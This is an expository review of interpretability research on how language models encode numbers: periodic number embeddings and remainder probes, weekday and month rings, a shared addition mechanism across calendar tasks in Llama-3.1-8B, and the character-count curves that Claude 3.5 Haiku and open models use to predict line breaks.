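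To test whether this code affects answers, the researchers built vectors that the probe decodes as particular numbers. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, they mixed the vector for the right answer into its activations. At the best layer and mixing strength, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. Later layers can evidently use the code, but because the researchers supplied the right answer, the experiment does not show how a model would reach it on its own.

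### Why a table of counts has the same periods

Fu and colleagues found the periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, in older word vectors such as GloVe, and in a plain table of number counts, which holds a single value per number and involves no learning. The same periods also appear in state-space models such as Mamba and recurrent networks such as xLSTM.

People's preference for round numbers probably explains the peaks in the table. *Large Scale Patterns of Number Use in Spoken and Written English*, an analysis of 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus, found that round numbers are more common than other numbers of similar size. *On Round Numbers* (2010) found the same pattern in Dutch, English, German and French text and linked roundness to three arithmetic properties called "10-ness", "2-ness" and "5-ness".

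A preference for multiples of 10 would be enough to produce all three periods. If every tenth count is higher than its neighbours, the counts form evenly spaced bumps, and their Fourier transform has peaks at period 10 and at simple fractions of it: 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2.

The training text could therefore explain much of the agreement on the 63 strongest frequencies. The sinusoidal probe's success on held-out numbers is better evidence of shared structure, because a single count per number is not enough to identify the number.

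### Spikes and remainders

Fu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agreement. Spectral convergence means models have the same periodic peaks in the Fourier spectrum of their number embeddings. Geometric convergence means a linear probe can read a number's remainder, such as its parity or last digit, from its embedding.

For N numbers with embeddings e(0) to e(N−1), the Fourier transform at frequency ν is

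F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ over n of e(n)·exp(−2πiνn)

The total power at period T, Φ_T, is the sum of ‖F(ν)‖² over the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T−1)/T. A large Φ_T corresponds to visible spikes.

Whether a probe can read a number's remainder after division by T depends on two other quantities, both defined by grouping the numbers into T classes by that remainder. The between-class scatter S_B measures how far the class averages lie from the overall average, and the within-class scatter S_W measures how far individual numbers lie from their own class average. Both are ordinary variances when each embedding is a single value, and matrices that record the spread in every direction when embeddings have more dimensions. Fu and colleagues prove that the total between-class scatter equals Φ_T/N, so the spikes measure how far apart the class averages are but contain no information about the scatter within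 classes.

Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

1. If Φ_T = 0, the class averages coincide and no linear probe can identify the remainder better than chance.
2. Φ_T can be as large as one likes while no linear probe beats chance, 1/T, by more than an arbitrarily small margin.

A small example illustrates the second part. Suppose each number from 0 to 3 has the one-dimensional embedding

e(n) = A·(n mod 2) + B·⌊n/2⌋

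The first term depends on whether *n* is odd or even. The second is 0 for the pair 0 and 1, and B for the pair 2 and 3.

| | e(0) | e(1) | e(2) | e(3) | Even average | Odd average | S_B | S_W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| A = 1, B = 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

With B = 0.1, a cut at 0.5 separates the even numbers from the odd ones. With B = 3, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, so any single cut misclassifies at least one number. Yet in both cases the class averages differ by 1, and Φ₂ is 4 × 0.25 = 1.

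With this alternation, the best possible accuracy falls as the list of numbers gets longer. It equals 1/T + (T−1)/N, which is 75% for these four numbers (T = 2, N = 4) and 10.9% for the last digits of 1,000 numbers (T = 10, N = 1,000).

The example works because both terms lie on the same line. If they pointed in different directions, a probe could read the first and ignore the second. In a real model, the question is therefore whether the scatter within classes falls along the directions that separate the classes. Fu and colleagues measure this with Fisher's discriminant D, the highest ratio of between-class to within-class scatter along any direction. They show that

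Φ_T / (N·(T−1)·λ_max) ≤ D ≤ Φ_T / (N·λ_min)

where λ_max and λ_min are the within-class scatter in its widest and narrowest directions. The ratio λ_max/λ_min is called the condition number. One network they trained had a condition number of 8,569, so for T = 10 the upper bound is about 77,000 times the lower one. With bounds this far apart, the spikes reveal almost nothing about whether a probe will work.

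The first part of the theorem is slightly too strong. If the numbers 0 to 3 have the embeddings 0, 1, 3 and 2, the even and odd numbers both have an average embedding of 1.5, and Φ₂ is zero. A cut at 0.5 still labels three of the four numbers correctly. The claim holds for logistic regression, the type of linear probe that Fu and colleagues used, because its best fit gives the embedding zero weight when the class averages are equal.

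### The same text in different networks

To find out what produces geometric convergence, Fu and colleagues trained several models of around 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. All of them used Llama 3's tokenizer. The researchers tested the probes on held-out numbers and reported Cohen's κ, which corrects accuracy for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

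They give it as a percentage, so 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

The transformer reached a κ of 96 for odd and even numbers and 85 for last digits. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network that carries a fixed-size memory from token to token, scored 95 and 78. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored no better than chance on either. Its period-10 power was larger than the transformer's, but its Fisher discriminant was about a hundred times smaller. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembles that of the table of counts, so its embeddings may record little more than how common each number is.

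The LSTM's smaller size (232 million parameters, against the transformer's 320 million) does not seem to be the main reason for its failure, because a 4-layer LSTM did no worse than the 12-layer one. Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, had a much larger effect. They reduced the condition number from 8,569 to 1,048 and raised κ to 85 for odd and even numbers and 39 for last digits. The lack of these connections therefore explains much of the LSTM's failure, but even with them, its score for last digits remained well below the transformer's.

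The optimizer, the procedure that updates a network's weights during training, also made a difference. Fu and colleagues compared AdamW, a variant of Adam, with a newer method called Muon. These are the scores for last digits:

| Model | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

Neither optimizer was best for every model. The spectra were nearly the same under both, so the optimizer changed how well the classes separated but not which periods appeared. The LSTM used AdamW, so its fairest comparison is with the transformer's 72.1.

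### What the model learns from text

Fu and colleagues next kept the transformer and the Muon optimizer fixed and removed information from the training text. In one version, they replaced the numbers in each text with a run of numbers from other texts, which preserved natural number sequences but broke their connection to the surrounding words. In another, they replaced every number with a random one, drawn according to how common each number is overall. They also limited how many numbers, or how many tokens, the model could see at once.

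| Training text | κ for last digits |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers in view | 77.2 |
| 64 tokens in view | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers in view | 53.0 |
| 8 tokens in view | 51.7 |
| 1 number in view | 45.0 |
| 2 tokens in view | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random | Chance |

The spikes remained in every version. The probe identified about 87% of last digits with the original text and 36% with swapped numbers.

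Several kinds of information contribute to the result. A model trained with one number in view at a time can learn only from the words around each number, and it scores 45.0. When the numbers are swapped, the model can learn from the sequences of numbers but not from the surrounding words, and it scores 28.8. Two older methods that build word vectors from co-occurrence, word2vec and PPMI, scored 29.3 and 27.1 on the original text. The transformer scores higher than both even with one number in view, so the training method matters as well as the information in the text.

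When fine-tuned on addition with 6-digit and 9-digit numbers, the model trained on the original text learned both tasks faster than the one trained on random numbers. This fits the idea that readable remainders help with addition, but the second model had never seen numbers used meaningfully, so it may have lacked other useful knowledge too.

### Remainders on which models differ

Fu and colleagues also ran their probe on eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. The table shows κ for five of them:

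| Model | Mod 2 | Mod 5 | Mod 10 | Mod 3 | Mod 7 | Mod 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 34.3 | −7.1 | −2.9 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 5.7 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 |

All eight models score above 98 for remainders that depend only on the last digit, but their scores for other remainders differ widely. For division by 3, the Llama 3 models' scores rise from 34.3 at 1 billion parameters to 73.7 at 3 billion and 99.8 at 8 billion. Mamba-2.8B scores 99.4 despite being slightly smaller than the 3-billion-parameter Llama, so size is not the only factor. Only DeepSeek-V3 has a high score for division by 7.

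Comparisons that focus on periods 2, 5 and 10 would miss these differences. For example, the generalized helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted has no circle of period 3, so it would describe Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B in the same way.

Agreement on last digits also holds for numbers that span several tokens. Fu and colleagues probed the last token of numbers up to 999,999 in a middle layer of seven of the models. Scores were between 98 and 100 for the last digit but stayed near zero for division by 7.

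A probe can score low on information that the model contains. In the 300-million-parameter transformer, κ was 85.4 for last digits but only 63.5 for remainders after division by 5. The last digit determines this remainder, so the model must contain more information about it than the second probe recovered. A linear probe for the remainder has to put numbers ending in 2 and 7 in the same class, which is hard if the model doesn't place them near each other.

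### Learning to add without text

Training on arithmetic can also produce readable remainders, depending on how the tokenizer splits the numbers. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition problems tokenized in chunks of up to three digits. When the operands had up to nine digits, κ was nearly perfect for 2, 5 and 10 with both optimizers. When every operand and answer was a single token, the spectrum varied with the optimizer and the random seed, and κ stayed near chance.

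Their explanation is that longer sums contain modular addition. To add 478,650 and 231,725, a model has to produce two tokens, 710 and 375. The second comes from 650 + 725 = 1,375, which leaves 375 and a carry of 1. Each output token is therefore

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

The remainder after division by 1,000 determines the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, because all three divide 1,000. These models also use the same embedding table for input and output, so learning to produce the right token shapes the number embeddings directly.

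Sums that fit in one token never wrap around, so the training examples would look the same under addition mod 1,000 or mod 1,111. They therefore do not favor periods that divide 1,000. One of the two networks trained with AdamW on these short sums learned to answer unseen ones, although its remainders were still unreadable. Like OLMo 2 32B, it shows that a model can add correctly without the usual number geometry.

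The choice of base affects which remainders a model learns. Fu and colleagues trained models on 6-digit addition in three bases:

| Base | Remainders the probe could read |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | None |

They attribute this pattern to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Addition mod 10 splits into separate additions mod 2 and mod 5, and addition mod 15 splits into additions mod 3 and mod 5. Addition mod 16 can't split this way because 16 is a power of a single prime.

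The base-16 model may still use circles. Small networks learn circles for addition mod 59 and mod 113, which can't be split into coprime factors either. The base-16 model had Fourier peaks at seemingly arbitrary frequencies, and a probe for remainders could miss circles at those frequencies. Further tests could use base 9, also a power of one prime, and base 12, which splits into 3 and 4. If the explanation is right, a probe should be able to read remainders in base 12 but not in base 9.

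## Calendar rings and one addition mechanism used for several tasks

Unlike ordinary sums, calculations with weekdays and months wrap around, so a model might well do them by moving around a circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found rings of weekdays and months in calendar order. They were testing the idea that language models represent every concept along a single direction. They counted a two-dimensional pattern as an exception only if it couldn't be broken down into simpler features. Latitude and longitude fail this test because they vary independently, and dog breeds fail it because only one applies at a time.

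### Finding the rings

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. A dictionary that can rebuild points all the way round a ring tends to have many entries in the same plane, with neighbouring entries pointing in similar directions. They therefore grouped similar entries, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the principal components. They did not search for calendar words in particular.

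In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, this produced 1,000 groups, including rings for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. An automatic score for two-dimensional patterns ranked the weekdays 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. Layer 8 of Mistral 7B had rings for weekdays and months, with "winter" between December and January. The researchers checked about 2,000 Mistral groups by hand and found no other clear examples, so either such rings are rare or the method misses many of them.

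They then gave three models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and counted the right answers:

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 can't do either task even though it has both rings. The statistics of text may be enough to produce a ring, whether or not the model uses it.

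### Moving a day to a new place on its ring

Engels and colleagues tested whether the ring affects the answer in the two larger models. They fitted a circle to the vectors at the weekday's token, using the first five principal components. To change Monday to Friday, they moved the vector to Friday's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as substituting the whole vector from a prompt about Friday. They also tried points inside and outside the circle and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention heads copy the day to the last token.

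Later layers therefore read the day from the ring. This doesn't show that they rotate it, because they could identify the day in the question from any arrangement of seven distinguishable points.

Positions between the days on the ring seem to mean little. Engels and colleagues found that, in Mistral, "very early on Monday" fell slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, which suggested that the ring represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar but small shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as far.

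Gupta and colleagues also asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the model's representation of Wednesday halfway to the next day along the ring changed the predicted time by barely a minute. Moving it the same distance along a direction that separates early from late times, outside the plane of the ring, changed the predicted time by one to two hours.

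When Gupta and colleagues moved a day around the ring at layer 2, Llama's output changed in steps, shifting little near each day and rapidly between days. Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL also showed seven regions of low sensitivity, one around each day. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the ring is better described as seven separate states arranged in a circle. Part of the step pattern in Llama comes from the scores of the weekday names, but a weaker pattern remained when they excluded those names.

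### Rotation or addition

A model might answer "six months after August" by rotating the month ring 180 degrees, as the Clock would. Engels and colleagues found some support for this. In layer 25 of Mistral, they subtracted everything that the starting day and the number of days each explain separately, and what remained was a clear ring of answers. They suggested that the late MLPs may use the Clock or the Pizza.

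Feucht and colleagues tested the guess in Llama-3.1-8B and found the procedure mentioned earlier, in which the model adds 6 and 8 and then converts 14 to February.

The first clue was the pattern of errors. With January counted as 1, the model answered every month question correctly when the starting month and the number of months added summed to 12 or less, but only 68% when the sum was between 13 and 24, and 31% when it was between 25 and 36. A model that rotated a ring should find "four months after November" as easy as "four months after January", because a ring has no starting point.

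But this clue depends on the model and the prompt. In tests by Engels and colleagues, 78 of the 144 month questions cross the end of the year, and Llama 3 8B missed only one of them. Mistral missed 13 of those 78 and 6 of the other 66, a much weaker pattern than in Llama-3.1-8B. Those tests also used a different prompt and counted an answer as right if the correct month scored higher than the other months. Interventions provide the stronger evidence for addition.

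### Distributed alignment search

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find where the model combines the month and the offset (the number of months to add). The method comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues' *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). DAS starts from a proposed procedure with named variables, here the starting month, the offset and the answer. It then looks for a subspace of the residual stream that holds one of these variables.

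Suppose the original prompt asks for one month after July, and a second prompt asks for three months after January. The proposed procedure predicts a different answer for each variable that one might copy from the second prompt into the first:

- Copying the starting month gives one month after January, which is February.
- Copying the offset gives three months after July, which is October.
- Copying the answer gives April.

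DAS copies only the part of the vector that lies in a chosen subspace:

h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the vectors from the original and second prompts, and the columns of R are *k* directions at right angles to each other. Training adjusts R so that the swap produces the predicted answer, while the model's weights stay fixed. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new prompt pairs for which the swap produces that answer.

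The researcher has to choose *k*, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) notes that this requires a manual search. Feucht and colleagues tried every size up to 8, and up to 16 for hours and plain addition. They trained a separate subspace for each task and variable, using 3,584 pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly, and tested it on 512 others. At the last token in layer 18, the best subspaces gave these accuracies:

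| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

In plain addition, the starting value and the offset are the two operands, and they are already hard to separate before the MLP.

A high score for the answer doesn't prove that the model has computed it, because a subspace that holds both inputs would pass the same test. Geiger and colleagues similarly found, in a task about whether one word implies another, that the subspace that seemed to hold this relation consisted of separate representations of the words. In Llama, however, the accuracy for the starting month drops by about 80 points immediately after the layer-18 MLP, which suggests that the MLP has combined the inputs and not just passed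 them on.

Feucht and colleagues then used Engels and colleagues' method to look for the month ring. They found it at the month's token in most layers. At the last token, a ring of answers appeared reliably only around layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18. However, they searched only the first five principal components, so they may have missed a ring in earlier layers. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues had found no obvious ring of answers in the leading components until they subtracted the effects of the inputs.

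The late ring does affect the output. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved activations along the weekday ring at layer 28 of the same model. As they moved from Monday to Thursday along the ring, the most likely answer became Tuesday and then Wednesday, while moving in a straight line made the output jump between days that are not neighbours. The model has already done the addition by layer 28, so this result fits a model that adds first and then represents the answer on a ring. Gupta and colleagues attribute the smooth change to the intervention being close to the output, because intervening at layer 2 on the same prompts changed the output in steps.

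### Moving sums between tasks

If the model computes 14 for "six months after August", its activations at layer 18 should be interchangeable with those for "6 + 8 =". Feucht and colleagues tested this by swapping activations between the two tasks in both directions, changing only the part of the vector that lies in the tasks' answer subspaces.

Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a month question should make the model answer February, whatever the question asks. This produced the expected answer about as often as the model answers month questions correctly on its own. It also worked at least 40% of the time for weekdays and hours.

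Copying from a month question into an addition problem should reveal the month question's sum. In over 60% of cases the model gave either the expected sum or that sum plus 100, such as 114 for 14, and it never named a month. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the extra 100 appears because calendar questions never need a hundreds digit. The model gave different numbers for questions with sums of 3 and 15, although both sums stand for March. This is the clearest evidence against pure rotation, because a ring with twelve positions cannot represent that difference.

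The test also shows that many errors arise when the model adds correctly but fails to convert the sum to the right month. For "twenty months after October", the sum is 30 and the answer is June. When the model got questions like this wrong, copying into an addition problem still revealed the correct sum in 63% of interventions.

Weekdays fit the account less well. In addition problems, sums involving weekdays came out 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. Another experiment's results were most consistent with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how the model numbers the weekdays.

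That other experiment used probes to change the sum directly. For each of several periods, the researchers trained two linear probes to read the cosine and sine of the sum, using only addition problems. They then used the probes' directions to set the angle on each period's circle in calendar questions. For "four months after March", where the sum is 7, setting every circle to the angle for 6 should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over many prompts, the intervention raised the probability of the intended answer in all four tasks.

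Results varied a lot between prompts. The method worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". It also required enlarging the circles to ten times their natural size, so under normal conditions other information in the vector must affect the answer too.

### Twenty-eight neurons

For each neuron in the layer-18 MLP, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of the vector it adds to the residual stream lies in a task's answer subspace. They kept the neurons that scored above a threshold chosen by eye. This left 28 neurons for addition (about 0.2% of the MLP), 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All but one of the neurons for the calendar tasks are among the 28 addition neurons.

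The 28 neurons fall into separate groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The neurons in a group become active periodically as the sum grows, and they write to the circle with the same period. Scaled by each neuron's activity, their vectors add up to an arrow that points towards the correct position. For "four hours after 18:00", the model needs the sum 18 + 4 = 22, and each circle handles part of the problem:

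| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Angle of the sum | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0, 2, 4, 6, … |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 504°, or 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, … |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 432°, or 72° | 2, 12, 22, 32, … |

These three circles show that the last digit is 2. The sum is at 36 degrees on the period-20 circle, which rules out 12 but not 2 or 42. A circle with a longer period could distinguish 2 from 42, but the neurons with periods 50 and 100 were almost inactive on this prompt. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods, because the 28 neurons alone mostly fail on sums of two large numbers.

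Two of the neurons have period 2, one active for odd sums and the other for even ones. Setting only these two to zero moved probability from the correct month to the months on either side, so the period-2 circle helps to separate neighbouring answers.

Llama's MLP multiplies two readings of its input to get each neuron's activity. For 17 of the 28 neurons in the hours task, one reading depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the offset. In one neuron, for example, the first reading is active for hours that are multiples of 5, and the second for offsets of 1, 6, 11 and so on. The Clock's angle-addition identity requires products of this kind, so the model could be using a version of the Clock on circles with base-10 periods, though these activity patterns don't prove it.

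To see how much the 28 neurons matter, Feucht and colleagues first set them to zero, then kept them and set every other neuron in the layer-18 MLP to zero. The calendar rows cover offsets of up to one full cycle:

| Task | Normal | Without the 28 neurons | Only the 28 in this MLP | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
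| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The 28 neurons therefore account for most of this MLP's contribution to each of the four tasks. But the model still does much better than guessing without them, so other neurons or other layers must also help produce the answers.

### How far the finding reaches

In Llama-3.1-8B, a ring can exist without the model using it to add. The month ring identifies the starting month and later represents the answer, but the main addition step works with numbers. Tasks with different geometries can also share a mechanism. Weekdays, months and hours have cycles of 7, 12 and 24, and plain addition has no cycle, yet all four tasks use the same neurons.

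The last step, from 14 to February, remains unexplained. No single number circle gives the month. On the period-10 circle, for example, 4 and 14 are in the same place but stand for April and February. Later layers could have a separate rule for each sum or compute the remainder after division by 12. The model does poorly on explicit questions about remainders, even with numbers as small as those in the calendar tasks, so if it does compute remainders here, it doesn't seem able to use that ability elsewhere.

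The circles may also be only part of what the model uses. Goodfire, the company where some of the researchers work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" because of the enlarged circles in its account of the work, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same model on month questions, and its number circles became sharper. Copying just the sharper circles for the two inputs into the original model raised its accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%.

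Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and caution that its mechanism may not exist in others. Todd and colleagues used the same model, so their results are not a replication. The evidence from other models is indirect. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, Engels and colleagues found a similar sequence of steps, in which MLPs process the starting value and the offset at their own tokens, attention heads copy the results to the last token, and MLPs there compute the answer. These steps are consistent with both rotation and addition.

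Other models do reuse arithmetic in new settings. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, that responds when the model has to add a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. The feature promotes answers ending in 5. It is active in plain sums and also when the model works out the year of a citation or fills in a spreadsheet. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports a different shared mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which counts down to a target length. Neither case shows that another model answers calendar questions by ordinary addition.

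Copying activations between addition problems and month questions would directly test whether another model uses the same addition mechanism for both. Mistral is a good candidate because it has the month ring and answers most month questions correctly. But it writes numbers one digit at a time, so copying from "six months after August" (8 + 6) into an addition problem could at first reveal only the 1 of 14.

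## Tracking line length: the character-count curve in two models

Feucht and colleagues traced calendar arithmetic in a single model. Line breaking allows a comparison between models, because researchers analyzed the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and others then looked for it in open models such as Llama-3.1-8B.

Many emails, source files and scanned documents wrap their text at a fixed width. To predict such text, a model has to start a new line whenever the next word won't fit, but it receives only tokens, which aren't labeled with their length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use an example wrapped to 50 characters, in which the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". The line has 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51 with the space, so the word belongs on a new line. If the atomic number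 were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because it brings the line to only 46 characters.

The line width isn't in the prompt, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. Gurnee and colleagues tested Haiku on prose they wrapped to widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

### From token lengths to a count

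Each token's vector already encodes the token's length. Attention heads in the first two layers turn these lengths into a rough count of the characters in the line. Each head attends to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. One head in the first layer switches after about four tokens. Before the switch, it writes a count of 5 to 20 characters to the residual stream. Afterward, it writes a count of about 40 (eight tokens of about five characters each), adjusted down if the recent tokens are short and up if they are long.

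Other heads switch at different points, so together they estimate the count more accurately. The five main heads in the first layer predict the true count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. The output of each first-layer head lies almost on a straight line, but their sum forms a curve.

In Haiku, the average vectors for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve. Six principal components explain 95% of the variance among these averages, and in the first three, the curve looks something like a helix. A linear probe after the second layer still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. A linear probe can do well on such a curve if the curve moves steadily in one overall direction.

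Gurnee and colleagues first looked for the mechanism using only probes and patching. They made little progress, partly because they were probing for the wrong quantities. They learned what to look for from sparse features, which are directions in a learned dictionary. Ten of these features together cover the curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count grows. Two or three are active at a time, and their relative strengths indicate a point between them. The resulting count is approximate, and probes trained to predict the exact number are typically off by about 5 characters.

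Two interventions show that Haiku uses the curve. Removing the curve's directions raised the model's loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminum example, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Doing this in only the curve's six directions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

### Why a curve works better than a line

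Suppose a model has to store the counts from 1 to 150 in vectors of length 1 or less. The limit is realistic because transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, so longer vectors don't help much. The further apart neighbouring counts are, the less likely noise is to confuse them:

| Code | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 |
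| One circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Two equal circles, with periods 150 and 30 | 4 | 0.151 |

Both circular codes put a count of 150 next to a count of 1, but an extra straight direction would separate the two counts. Another drawback of the second circle is that counts 30 apart share a position on it. The cosine similarity between two counts falls to about −0.10 when they are 15 apart, then rises to 0.65 when they are 30 apart. Gurnee and colleagues found a fainter rebound in Haiku. They call it ringing and attribute it to packing many values into few dimensions.

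A curve also makes it easier to compare two quantities. An attention head decides where to attend by taking the dot product of a vector from the current token (the query) and one from an earlier token (the key). If the count *i* and the width *k* both lie on a line through zero, this product is proportional to *i* × *k*. It keeps growing with either number and has no peak where they are close. On a circle with period T, the head can first rotate one of them:

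score = cos(2π(i + ε − k)/T)

This score is highest when ε characters remain (k − i = ε). The same rotation works for every width. The Clock scores its candidate answers in a similar way.

### Sensing the end of the line

Haiku's heads do something similar with a more complicated curve. Each line-break token encodes the width of the line it ends, using a separate curve. In the residual stream, the probe directions for a character count and an equal line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. The query and key weights of one "boundary head" twist the two curves so that the similarity rises to nearly 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

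One boundary head can't distinguish all the distances to the line's end, because its output can be much the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Other heads twist the curves by different amounts and respond most at other distances. Each head's output varies almost along a line, but the sum of three heads forms a curve that separates all the distances. Two principal components capture 92% of the variance in the averages for characters remaining. As before, removing the plane they define mainly harmed the prediction of line breaks. Changing the position within that plane altered the prediction in the aluminum example.

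The model still has to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. About 90% of the way through the network, it represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so their sum preserves both, like the two coordinates of a point on a map. Cases where the word exactly fits lie roughly along a diagonal, and a flat boundary separates them from cases where it is too long. In the example, 8 characters remain, which is enough for "tin" (4 with its space) but not for "aluminum" (9).

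On real text, a boundary of this kind ranked a random line break above a random other token 91% of the time. It does not fully explain the decision to break a line, including how Haiku handles words that span several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues also did not work out how Haiku combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width.

### Strings that disrupt the count

In git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file, some of the heads that count characters attend to the string @@ instead of the previous line break. Gurnee and colleagues inserted @@ into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads then attended to @@ as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line.

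They tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most only moderately changed the probability of a line break, which was originally 0.79. The few that disrupted it badly mostly looked like code or delimiters. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have larger effects. This test of a prediction about behaviour supports the account of the heads more strongly than the shape of the curve does.

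### The same curve in Llama

Todd and colleagues looked for the curve in Llama-3.1-8B before they fine-tuned the model to sharpen it. Llama is less reliable at predicting line breaks. On text wrapped to widths of up to 300 characters, its first predicted line break was off by 13.5 characters on average, and by 32.9 when it had seen only one to three earlier lines.

Linear probes trained to predict the character count at each layer worked best in the early layers, with a peak R² of 0.86 at layer 5, and were less accurate in later ones. At layer 5, three principal components explain 96.8% of the variance among the average vectors for each count. As the count grows, two of them trace a circle and the third rises almost steadily, forming a helix that completes a turn about every 155 characters.

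Removing these three components at layer 5 raised the error at width 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had no effect. The random directions are a fairly weak control, because they usually hold far less of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues also compared line breaks with other tokens, which is better evidence that the damage is specific to line breaking.

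Todd and colleagues also used probes for the count and for its sine and cosine to identify a helix. Removing those three directions had little effect at widths up to 150 but increased the error on longer lines. A direction can therefore predict the count well without the model depending on it. The result also leaves unclear how much the helical shape itself matters.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) searched more widely, using 1,000 documents wrapped to 150 characters:

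| Model | Correct line breaks | Best probe R² | Best layer | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not given | 0.79 | 5 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.74 | 3 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (family) | 0.49 | 18 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (family) | 0.36 | 6 | 78.8% |

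Probes recover the character count about equally well from the two Pythia models, but the larger model gets far more line breaks right. A readable count therefore does not guarantee good line breaks. Because T-Tech did not intervene on the models, these results show that the count is present but not whether the models use it.

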